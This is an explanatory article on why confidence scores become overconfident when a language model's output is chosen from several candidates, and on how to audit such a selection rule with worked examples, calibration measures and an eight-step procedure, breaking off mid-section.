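# Confidence calibration when a language model's output is selected from several candidates: causes of overconfidence and how to audit a selection rule

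## What a selection rule does and what its confidence should mean

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the text so far. After "The total comes to $", the token "32" might get 0.55 and "36" might get 0.25, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a text is its sequence probability, the chance that the model would produce exactly that text for that input.

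The simplest way to turn the probabilities into text is sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, appends it, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values concentrate them on the most likely tokens, and higher values make them more even. Because each token is drawn at random, two samples for the same question can contain different reasoning and end in different answers.

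Many systems use that variation by producing several outputs for one input, comparing them and returning one. Each output being compared, whether finished or partly written, is a candidate, and the number used to compare candidates is a score. The selection rule is the full procedure from input to returned output: the generator, the number of candidates, the scorer and the method of picking the winner. Changing any of these makes a different rule, so voting over 5 samples and voting over 50 need separate audits.

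*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the rules in common use. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It never revises a choice, so it can miss a text that starts with a slightly less probable token and continues with much more probable ones. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts, say five. At each step, it extends all five with every possible next token and keeps the five resulting texts with the highest sequence probability.

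Other rules work on complete candidates. Best-of-N samples N candidates and returns the one with the highest score, which often comes from a second model. That model may be a verifier, which estimates whether a candidate is correct, or a reward model, which is trained, often on human preferences, to predict how good a candidate is. Best-of-N is a form of reranking, which takes a list of candidates from any source, including beam search, and reorders them by a new score. Researchers in parsing and speech recognition used reranking long before large language models existed.

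Majority voting samples several candidates and returns the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, using 40 samples per question on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a leading model at the time, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Selection is common because it can produce gains of this size.

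### One question, five candidates

In an invented example, a school buys 6 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 8 and sells the rest for 50 cents each, and a model is asked how much money the school takes in. The correct answer is $32, for 64 pencils. Suppose the model produces the five solutions below.

| Candidate | Working | Answer | Sequence probability (per million) | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
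| 1 | Multiplies 72 pencils by 50 cents, ignoring the free ones | $36 | 14 | 0.41 |
| 2 | Subtracts 8 pencils from 72, then multiplies | $32 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 3 | Starts from $36 and deducts $4 for the free pencils | $32 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 4 | Starts from $36 and deducts $8 | $28 | 3 | 0.93 |
| 5 | Prices five full boxes, then four loose pencils | $32 | 1 | 0.84 |

Sequence probabilities are normally tiny. A sequence of fifty tokens, each with a typical probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 14 in a million.

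A beam search that finished with these five candidates would return the most probable text, candidate 1, whose answer is $36. Best-of-5 with this verifier returns candidate 4, whose answer is $28. Majority voting returns $32, which has three of the five votes and is correct, but it would have returned $36 if most of the samples had overlooked the free pencils.

### Three things a high score may mean

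The winning scores in the example were 14 in a million, 60% and 0.93. They can't be compared, because they measure different things.

Sequence probability measures how probable one exact text is under the model. Each additional token multiplies it by a number no greater than one, so long solutions tend to score low regardless of their quality. The most probable sequence also need not look like a typical output. Welleck and colleagues repeat the example of a coin with a 51% chance of heads. If it is flipped 100 times, the single most probable sequence is 100 heads, though nobody should expect to see it. Correcting for length doesn't make sequence probability a measure of correctness. When Wang and colleagues applied this correction to PaLM-540B's sampled solutions, the probabilities came out close together, and weighting the votes by them gave almost the same accuracy as counting votes equally.

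A vote share measures how often the model gives an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that the share among samples estimates the answer's total probability over all the ways of writing it. This is why $32 can get 60% of the votes even though each text that leads to it has a probability of a few millionths. With five samples, the estimate moves in steps of 20 percentage points. More samples would make it finer, but it would still be what *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls "an agreement quantity, not a correctness quantity". For example, if a model misreads a question the same way every time, its wrong answer has a vote share of 100%.

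A verifier's score is meant to predict correctness. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem, labelled each by whether it reached the right final answer, and trained a model to output the probability that a solution is correct. Some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and these labels count them as correct. A reward model's score usually only ranks candidates. A reward of 3.1 puts one candidate above another at 2.4, but the scale has no fixed relation to the probability that either is correct.

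From here on, confidence means the probability the system reports that an output is correct. A sequence probability or a vote share can be good evidence for this probability, and a developer can fit a conversion from either score to it, but neither score is a confidence by itself. If a system prints "60% confident" beside an answer because three of five samples agreed, that figure is a claim about correctness, and somebody has to test it. The verifier's 0.93, which belonged to a wrong answer in the example, needs the same testing.

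### Calibration and the confidence gap

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives the usual example: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The same must hold at every other confidence level the system reports.

A simpler summary is the confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. Suppose a system returns ten outputs, five with 90% confidence and five with 70%, so its mean confidence is 80%. If six of the ten are correct, the gap is 80 − 60 = +20 points, which means the system was overconfident on these outputs. With eight correct the gap would be zero, and with nine it would be −10, which is underconfidence. Ten outputs are far too few to show that a real system is overconfident, because a perfectly calibrated one would get six or fewer of these right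 about 11% of the time by chance.

The gap between confidence and accuracy can be sizeable even before any selection takes place. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on a range of question sets. The models averaged 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, a gap of +9 points. The gap varied widely with difficulty. On the hardest version of a task of guessing a person's lifespan, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true success probability was 9.6%, but nearly all the models were underconfident on easy reading and science questions. A system tested on a mix of easy and hard inputs can therefore show a gap near zero because opposite errors cancel, and the gap will reappear when the mix changes.

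### Calibration is not ranking

Calibration is how closely confidence values match the share of outputs that are correct. Ranking, which many papers call discrimination, is how consistently correct outputs get higher confidence than wrong ones. A scorer can easily be good at one and bad at the other. Below, three invented scorers rate the same ten outputs, six of which are correct.

| Scorer | Confidence in the six correct outputs | Confidence in the four wrong outputs | Mean confidence | Confidence gap | Ranking |
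|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 91% | +31 points | Perfect |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | None |
| C | 50% | 75% | 60% | 0 | Reversed |

Scorer A separates right outputs from wrong ones perfectly, but the outputs it scores at 85% are always wrong. Scorer B is calibrated, but its scores don't help the user decide which outputs to trust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy, which has zero calibration error but gives right and wrong answers identical scores. Scorer C's confidence is correct on average, but its individual scores are misleading, so a confidence gap of zero doesn't establish calibration.

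Measures of ranking have the opposite weakness: they don't test whether confidence matches accuracy. The usual one, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every confidence doesn't change AUROC. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an extreme example in which 10,000 outputs have a perfect AUROC even though their confidence never exceeds 0.001.

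*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of confidence and found an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bands) of about 4 points for each, with no statistically clear difference among them. Yet consensus among a model's answers had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence, meaning that it separated likely successes from likely failures far better. The calibration figures alone would not have shown this difference. Their similarity also calls for some caution, because the pooled figures cover different questions for each source.

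Even good papers blur the distinction between calibration and ranking. In a footnote to their self-consistency paper, Wang and colleagues describe a ranking failure as poor calibration. They infer from the similar probabilities of sampled solutions that the model "is not well calibrated and thus cannot distinguish well" between correct and wrong ones.

A selection rule uses both the ranking and the calibration of its scores. Picking the winner depends only on the order of the candidates for one input, so any conversion that preserves that order leaves the winner unchanged. Deciding what to do with the winner requires comparing scores across inputs, and their values matter for that decision. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a correction of badly inflated confidence on MedQA, a set of medical questions. The correction compressed values between 0.5 and 1.0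 into a range from about 0.50 to 0.62 but kept their order, so the available trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors did not change. Ranking determines which trade-offs are available, and an operator needs calibration to know which of them a particular threshold will deliver.

### The question an audit answers

An audit of a selection rule asks: among the outputs this rule returns with a given confidence, how many are correct? For a confidence level c, it estimates

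P(correct | the rule returned the output, confidence = c)

and compares the result with c. A test on candidates taken one at a time estimates something else, P(correct | confidence = c), over all candidates, including the many that the rule would have discarded.

These two quantities can differ widely. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested their own 9-billion-parameter verifier. Among individual responses with a confidence of 80–90%, 92% were correct, so its confidence was if anything too low. When they used the same verifier to pick the best of 32 responses, only 78% of the winners in that confidence band were correct. Picking the highest score favours candidates whose scores are too high, an effect decision theorists call the optimizer's curse.

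A single answer can't show whether a selection rule is calibrated. The $28 answer at 0.93 confidence might be one of the 7 in 100 that a calibrated rule gets wrong at that level, or it might be typical of a rule whose selected answers are right half the time. To find out, an auditor runs the complete rule on many questions with known answers, keeps only the answers it returns, groups them by confidence and counts the correct ones in each group.

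The count matters when a system uses confidence to decide what to do with an output. Zhuang and colleagues have in mind systems that either act on an answer, pass the question to a stronger model or defer to a human reviewer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) studies a simpler system that shows a candidate answer only if its calibrated probability exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns "I don't know".

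Suppose an operator of such a system accepts every answer with a confidence of 80% or more without review, and 1,000 returned answers fall in the 80–90% band. An operator who relies on the 92% accuracy that the StartLux verifier achieved on individual responses would expect 80 of them to be wrong. At the 78% accuracy it achieved on selected responses, the expected number is 220.

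## Why choosing the highest score makes confidence too high

The operator who expected 80 wrong answers and got 220 used the same verifier throughout. The extra errors came from the selection step, which can produce them in three ways. Scores contain random error, so the highest score tends to belong to a candidate whose error raised it. All the candidates for a question share its difficulty, and the losing scores contain information about that difficulty that the winning score alone does not. A scorer can also make consistent mistakes, and searching through many candidates tends to find them.

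### Noise in the scores

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in decision analysis. An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate.

In the simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Any option the analyst picks is worth zero, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 such options, the highest estimate averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay on the paper.

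*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof for the general case. Write μ for an option's true value and v for its estimate. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. Then

μ_k − v_k ≤ μ_k − v_m ≤ μ_m − v_m

The first step holds because k has the highest estimate, so v_k is at least v_m. The second holds because m is the best option, so μ_m is at least μ_k. Over many repetitions the right-hand side averages zero, because the estimate for m is unbiased and which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates. The left-hand side, which is the chosen option's true value minus its estimate, must therefore average zero or less. It averages zero only if the highest estimate always belongs to the best option.

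The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a set of their simulation results for three options. When the true values are one noise standard deviation apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 originally reported. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 92% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.21.

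### Sixteen candidates with noisy scores

A language model's candidates usually differ in quality, so a more useful example lets true quality vary. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score is the true quality plus an independent normal error with the same mean and standard deviation.

Variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected highest score is therefore 1.41 × 1.77, or about 2.50.

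Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average they contribute equally to any particular score. For example, a candidate that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. The highest of 16 scores is 2.50 on average, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
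| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

In this example, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than a random candidate, while a perfect scorer would pick one 1.77 better. Adding candidates raises both the winner's quality and how much its score overestimates that quality.

Halving every score removes the bias. The same candidate still wins, but its reported score now averages 1.25, the same as its average quality. The halved score is a posterior mean, which is the expected true quality given the evidence and a prior. The prior describes how quality varies before anyone has seen a score. Smith and Winkler recommend replacing raw estimates with posterior means in general.

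Choosing the candidate with the highest exact posterior mean does not cause overconfidence. Suppose a system computes each candidate's expected quality given all the scores, then picks the candidate with the highest value. The scores already determine the winner, so knowing which candidate won adds no information, and the winner's expected quality is still the value the system computed. This is true for every possible set of scores, so it is also true on average, regardless of the number of candidates.

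In a passage quoted in the discussion below *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler call the key issue "proper conditioning". The raw scores are unbiased for a given true quality, meaning that if a verifier with independent errors rated one candidate many times, the ratings would average out to its true quality. But a user knows the score and wants to estimate the quality, which requires averaging over all the candidates that could have received that score. High scores belong disproportionately to candidates with positive errors.

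The protection depends on how accurate the prior is. A developer who believed that true quality had a variance of 4 instead of 1 would multiply the scores by 0.8 and report 2.0 for a winner whose expected quality is 1.25. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that people's priors will generally be wider than the true distribution because they reflect ignorance, so some of the bias usually remains.

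Ranking candidates by posterior mean instead of raw score can also change which one is selected when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one candidate scores 2.0 with a noise variance of 3, and another scores 1.5 with a noise variance of 0.5. With the prior from the example, their posterior means are 0.5 and 1.0, so the second candidate is selected despite its lower raw score.

### Separating real differences from luck

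Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply the same statistics to systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposes several rewrites, the system scores them on a small set of test questions, and it keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang assume normal distributions and derive how far the measured gain of the best-scoring rewrite exceeds its true gain on average:

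overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ + E[c]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a round, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between the rewrites. κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, where n is the number of rewrites. It is about 1.03 for four rewrites and 1.77 for 16. The last term is the average of c, an error common to all the rewrites. For instance, if the current instruction happened to do badly on these questions, every rewrite's measured gain will be too high. The common error can't affect which rewrite wins, but it is included in the reported gain. It averages zero on fresh questions but may not on questions the system has used before.

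In the 16-candidate example, h² is 0.5, σ is 1.41, κ is 1.77 and c is zero, so the formula again gives an overstatement of 1.25. Using a better scorer, with half the standard deviation of noise, cuts the overstatement to 0.39 and raises the winner's expected quality from 1.25 to 1.58. Reducing the number of candidates from 16 to four instead cuts the overstatement to 0.73 but lowers the expected quality to 0.73.

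Selection also favors lucky errors when a single candidate has to pass a threshold. Hu and Tang consider a harmful rewrite whose true effect is −e, measured with zero-mean noise of standard deviation e. The system accepts the rewrite only if its measured gain is positive, which requires an error of more than e and happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53e, so the accepted rewrite shows an average gain of 0.53e even though it makes the system worse by e.

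To compare the theory with real loops, Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and measured the results on 600 questions the loops had not used. They could apply the formula, adjusted for acceptance, to 72 rewrites accepted in the first round. With 16 test questions per round, the measured gains overstated the real ones by an average of 9.1 percentage points, against a predicted 9.0. With 64 questions the overstatement was 3.2 points against a predicted 3.8, and with 256 it was 0.1 against 1.3. The predictions were much less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77, a set of customer queries to a bank, the overstatement with 16 questions was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, though each figure for a single setting is based on only a handful of accepted rewrites. The theory predicts the average size of the effect well, but it isn't reliable enough for an auditor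 to use to estimate the confidence gap of one particular system.

### When the whole question is hard

Zhuang and colleagues calibrated verifiers on individual responses and still found overconfidence among the selected responses in nearly every case. Noise alone can't explain this. The scores of a verifier calibrated on individual candidates already correspond to the halved scores in the Gaussian example, so choosing the highest should not cause overconfidence.

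The halving worked because the candidates were independent and the prior was known, so the losing scores contained no information about the winner. Candidates for the same question are rarely independent, because the question's difficulty affects all of them.

In an invented example, half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and a verifier gives each candidate a high or a low score.

| Question | Candidates with a high score | Correct among high scorers | Correct among low scorers |
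|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| Hard | 20% | 35% | 10% |

Across all candidates, 80% of those with high scores come from easy questions and 20% from hard ones. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 35%, or 83%. The same calculation gives 18% for candidates with low scores. A verifier that assigns a confidence of 0.83 to high scores and 0.18 to low ones is therefore perfectly calibrated on individual candidates.

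Now let the system draw N candidates and return one with a high score if there is any, choosing at random among ties.

| N | High-scoring winners that come from hard questions | Accuracy of high-scoring winners | Overall accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 83% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 37% | 73% | 59.8% | 69.6% | +9.8 points |
| 16 | 49% | 65% | 64.6% | 82.1% | +17.4 points |

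(The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

A single attempt at a hard question gets a high score 20% of the time. The chance that at least one attempt does is 59% with four attempts and 97% with 16. On easy questions, the chance starts at 80%, so it can rise by at most 20 percentage points. Extra attempts therefore produce many more selected answers with high scores on hard questions, where a high-scoring answer is correct only 35% of the time, than on easy ones.

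The individual candidates are as good at N = 16 as at N = 1, and the verifier scores them in the same way. Overall accuracy is 14 points higher at N = 16, but mean confidence is almost 32 points higher. With still more candidates, accuracy approaches 65% and mean confidence approaches 83%, leaving a gap of 18 points.

The losing scores help predict whether the winner is correct, but the verifier's confidence doesn't reflect them. With four candidates, a high-scoring winner has a 39% chance of being correct if no other candidate scored high, 65% if one other did, 91% if two others did and 95% if all three did. The verifier's confidence is 83% in every case. A system that computed its confidence from all four scores would be calibrated after selection.

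Zhuang and colleagues prove a general version of this last point. If a confidence is correct given all the information that determines whether the system returns the candidate, it remains correct after selection. Their correction, which a later section examines, approximates that information with quantities such as the number of candidates and their mean score.

### The general result and its assumptions

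The appendix to *StartLux-Decision* also contains a proposition that covers continuous scores and any number of difficulty levels. It supposes that each question has some level of easiness, and that the candidates for a question are independent draws once this level is fixed. It then makes two further assumptions:

- At any given score, candidates for easier questions are at least as likely to be correct as candidates for harder ones.
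- Easier questions tend to yield higher scores. More exactly, the chance that a candidate scores below any given value never rises as questions get easier.

Under these assumptions, the accuracy of selected outputs with a given score cannot rise as the number of candidates, N, grows. If the verifier is calibrated at N = 1, then at larger N the selected outputs will be correct at most as often as their confidence indicates.

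A candidate that scores 0.85, for example, wins only if all the others score lower. Adding another candidate multiplies the chance of such a win by the probability that the new one also scores below 0.85. By the second assumption, this probability is lowest on the easiest questions, so each added candidate shifts the mix of wins at 0.85 from easy questions toward hard ones. By the first assumption, a score of 0.85 is no more reliable on hard questions than on easy ones, so the average accuracy of winners at that score falls or stays the same.

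In symbols, the weight of questions with easiness θ among winners with score s is proportional to

h(θ) × f(s | θ) × F(s | θ)^(N − 1)

where h describes how common each level of easiness is, f is the density of scores at that level, and F is the probability of scoring below s. Only the last factor depends on N.

Both assumptions allow for the possibility that easiness makes no difference. If it makes no difference in either one, accuracy at a given score stays the same however large N is. A score that already took full account of difficulty would be equally reliable on easy and hard questions, so a change in the mix of easy and hard questions wouldn't matter. If easy and hard questions produced the same distribution of scores, the mix wouldn't change.

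Reversing one of the assumed relationships can reverse the effect. Suppose a verifier favours elaborate solutions, so that hard questions attract higher scores, but any given score is still more reliable on easy questions. Adding candidates would then shift the winners at a fixed score towards easy questions, and a calibrated verifier would become underconfident. If both relationships were reversed, accuracy at a fixed score would again fall as the number of candidates grew. If either relationship changed direction partway through the difficulty range, the proposition would give no prediction.

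This proof also doesn't cover the finished texts in a beam search, which often share most of their words and so aren't independent attempts, even at a known level of difficulty.

Nobody can observe easiness directly, so Zhuang and colleagues used the mean score of a response's competitors as a stand-in. Among responses that their 9-billion-parameter verifier scored between 0.8 and 0.9, accuracy was 75.6% when the competitors' mean score was low, 93.4% when it was in the middle and 98.3% when it was high. Such large differences between responses with almost the same confidence are consistent with the first assumption, though Zhuang and colleagues note that they don't establish it.

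### Consistent errors in the scorer

One safeguard against lucky scores is to pick the winner with one set of scores and take its confidence from another. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that this works if the second set has independent errors and is unbiased for every option. A candidate that won through a lucky first score is then no more likely to get a lucky second one. Machine learning developers apply the same logic in sample splitting, where they choose a model on one part of the data and measure its performance on another.

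*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how much it matters that the second set be unbiased for every option. The paper studies organisations that fit a model to past data, use it to make better decisions, and then report the model's own predictions as the expected benefit.

Their first example, with numbers chosen for convenience, is a treatment whose dose ranges from 0 to 1. The true benefit rises steadily from 0 at a dose of 0 to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all doses, fits a straight line through the origin. The line is close to the true benefit at nearly every dose, and its root-mean-square error is about 6 points. Moving the peak closer to 1 makes this error as small as one likes.

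The analyst then looks for the dose with the highest predicted benefit. The predictions rise in a straight line with dose, so the analyst picks the highest dose, 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 but the true benefit is 0. By choosing the highest prediction, the analyst has picked a dose in the narrow range where the model is badly wrong.

The error comes from misspecification, which means that no model of the chosen type, here a straight line, can represent the truth. Splitting the data doesn't help, because a second analyst with a fresh unlimited sample would fit exactly the same line, so agreement between the two fits doesn't show that either is correct.

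A more flexible type of model can still make consistent errors, because it needs regularisation, a penalty that shrinks effects supported by little data. In a second example, a person's chance of success depends on a personal trait and not on the city where an agency places them. Almost everyone in the past data went to city B, so the data barely show whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B. The penalised model attributes half of the effect to the trait in general and half to the trait in B only.

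The model's predictions are accurate for city B, which accounts for nearly all of the data. For city A, it predicts half the trait's true effect, so A looks attractive for everyone whose trait is unfavourable. The model predicts a gain from sending these people to A, but the true gain is zero. A model trained on a separate sample makes the same error, so it appears to confirm the gain.

Bastani and colleagues then built a larger simulation, modelled on a real programme that matches refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, in which no assignment could raise expected employment. The standard method nevertheless estimated gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range claimed in published studies of refugee matching. The method can therefore produce estimates of this size when there are no gains. This doesn't show that the published gains are false, and Bastani and colleagues report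 that one of the teams behind those studies has since confirmed gains with a method that relies on observed outcomes.

A test on ordinary data measures the model's average error over decisions people made in the past, but the bias in a predicted benefit is the model's average error over the decisions the optimizer picks. If the optimizer concentrates on rare cases, this bias can be large even when the test finds an average error close to zero.

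A verifier that ranks many candidates is in a similar position, although Bastani and colleagues did not study language models. It is trained mostly on ordinary candidates but used to pick extreme ones. Suppose that 1% of a model's solutions contain a type of mistake that the verifier never detects, and that these solutions are so tidy that they always get the highest score. In a test on individual candidates, the mistake appears in only one output in a hundred and is easy to overlook. With 32 independent candidates per question, there is a 28% chance that at least one contains the mistake, in which case a flawed solution is selected. With 100 candidates, the chance is 63%. A second verifier trained on similar data may well miss the same mistake, so its agreement would be weak evidence that the selected solution is correct.

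Bastani and colleagues conclude that evaluators should not use predictions in place of outcomes when judging the chosen decisions. Outcomes are hard to get in their field, since nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in a different city. An auditor of a selection rule can get them more easily, by using questions with known answers and checking whether the returned output is correct.

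## How to test the confidence of selected outputs

The audit takes eight steps, which apply to any rule that returns one output per problem.

### The audit, step by step

1. Fix the whole selection rule before looking at any test results. Write down the generator and its version, the prompt, the temperature, the number of candidates, the scorer, how the rule breaks ties, and how the system turns the winning score into a confidence. An auditor who tries several rules and reports the best one has made a selection too, so the overstatement that Hu and Tang measured applies to the audit itself. Suppose ten rules all have a true accuracy of 78% and each gets its own 200 test problems. The best of the ten results will be about 4.5 points too high on average.

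2. Draw the problems from the intended use, in the mix of difficulty that the system will meet there. Good training data is no substitute for this. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a classifier trained on 5% of the available data had a confidence gap of +4.8 points, and one trained on all of it had a gap of +6.6. The paper recommends checking calibration on held-out data from the deployment distribution.

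3. Split by problem, never by candidate. If some part of the system needs fitting, such as the conversion from score to confidence, fit it on one set of problems and test it on another. Splitting the candidates at random would put nearly every problem in both sets, and the conversion would look better than it will on new problems. Reworded versions of a problem belong on the same side as the original. Zhuang and colleagues split their data by source problem in this way and repeated the split 20 times.

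4. Run the rule as deployed, including its time limits and whatever it does when no candidate is usable. Save every candidate with its score as well as the winner.

5. Label each returned output as correct or wrong, without looking at its confidence. Label the discarded candidates too if the budget allows, because they show how well the rule chooses.

6. Compare confidence with accuracy on the returned outputs only, using the measures described below.

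7. Repeat the comparison at several values of N, and for each generator and task. Include N = 1, which shows how much of the gap exists without selection. In the tests by Zhuang and colleagues described earlier, 111 of 113 combinations of generator and verifier were overconfident at N = 16, and the gap grew with N in all 126 runs. A good result at N = 4 is therefore weak evidence about N = 16. For best-of-N and majority voting, an auditor who has saved 32 candidates per problem can imitate N = 4 by drawing four of them at random. Beam search needs a new run for each width, because the width affects which partial texts survive.

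8. Compute intervals by resampling problems. Draw as many problems as the test set contains, with replacement, and keep all the outputs of each problem together. Recalculate the measure, repeat this 1,000 times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual outputs in step 8 can make an audit look far more precise than it is. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, language models try to name a secret word from another model's internal activations. Each method has 6,000 samples per model, but they come from only 20 secret words, each combined with 300 pairs of prompts. If results for the same word had a correlation of just 0.1, the 6,000 samples would estimate average accuracy about as precisely as 194 independent ones. With data like these, an auditor should resample the secret words rather than individual outputs.

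### Confidence gap, reliability diagram and ECE

In the formulas below, n is the number of returned outputs, p_i is the confidence of output i, and y_i is 1 if that output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence gap is

gap = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in the average signed difference between confidence and accuracy (see the first section). Calculating the signed differences bin by bin doesn't prevent this, because they add up to the same total.

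A reliability diagram shows such cancellation. The auditor groups the outputs into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. Bins on the diagonal are calibrated, and those below it are overconfident. The StartLux verifier's 80–90% bin lies above the diagonal for individual responses and below it for the winners of best-of-32.

The diagram can mislead when a bin holds few outputs. Selection makes this likely because it concentrates the selected outputs in the highest bins, leaving few in the others. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* scales each point to its share of the outputs and omits bins with fewer than nine outputs.

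Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With n_m outputs in bin m,

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − mean confidence_m|

Taking absolute values stops the bins from cancelling each other, so ECE is never smaller than the size of the confidence gap. In the easy-and-hard example from the previous section, ECE is 0 over all candidates. Among the winners at N = 16, 98.6% have a confidence of 83% but are right only 65.4% of the time, which adds 17.3 points to ECE. The other 1.4% have a confidence of 18% and are right 10% of the time, which adds 0.1 points and brings ECE to 17.4.

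A low ECE doesn't mean the confidence is useful. A rule that reports its overall accuracy for every output, like scorer B in the first section, has an ECE of zero. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this case as a reason to report a ranking measure as well. Real systems can come close to this case. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) warns that ECE may stay deceptively low when a model's confidence values collapse into a narrow range around its average accuracy.

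Errors can also cancel inside a bin. If half of a bin's outputs have 81% confidence and are right 89% of the time, and the other half have 89% confidence and are right 81% of the time, the bin contributes nothing to ECE. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) points out that binning therefore underestimates the calibration error of continuous scores when data are unlimited. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) advises anyone who must use a binned ECE to add the bin width to it. With ten equal-width bins, this adds 10 percentage points, which is safe but very large for an audit meant to detect gaps of about that size.

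### Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better. Unlike ECE, it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a system gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. To see where a score comes from, group the outputs that share a confidence. Write w_k for group k's share of the outputs, p_k for its confidence, a_k for its accuracy, and a for the accuracy of all outputs together. Then

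Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − a_k)² − Σ w_k (a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first sum is the calibration term, which is zero for a calibrated rule. The sum subtracted from it is resolution, which grows as the groups differ more in accuracy. The remaining term, a(1 − a), depends only on overall accuracy. It makes Brier scores hard to compare across tasks or values of N, because a rule can improve its score just by being right more often. If confidence values are continuous, the auditor has to bin them to form the groups, which makes the decomposition approximate.

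AUROC covers ranking alone, and ties count as half. The table gives all of these measures for the easy-and-hard example.

| N | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE (points) | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 50.5% | 0 | 0.144 | 0 | 0.106 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 59.8% | 69.6% | 9.8 | 0.186 | 0.010 | 0.064 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 64.6% | 82.1% | 17.4 | 0.255 | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.52 |

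The answers get better as N grows, but the confidence gets worse in every respect. At N = 16, reporting 64.6% for every output would give a Brier score of 0.229, better than the 0.255 from the verifier's own confidence. Most of the deterioration comes from lost resolution, which an audit that reported only ECE would miss. With 16 candidates, nearly every problem has at least one that scores high, so nearly every selected output has the same confidence, and AUROC falls almost to the chance level of 0.5.

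Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, report the measures together for Gemma 3 12B on questions about the latitudes of cities. After they adjusted the model's confidence using separate data, it had an ECE of 9 points, a Brier score of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.88. Its confidence ranked its answers well but still differed noticeably from its accuracy.

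### Selective error against coverage

An operator who accepts only outputs above a threshold t wants to know how many outputs that leaves and how many of them are wrong:

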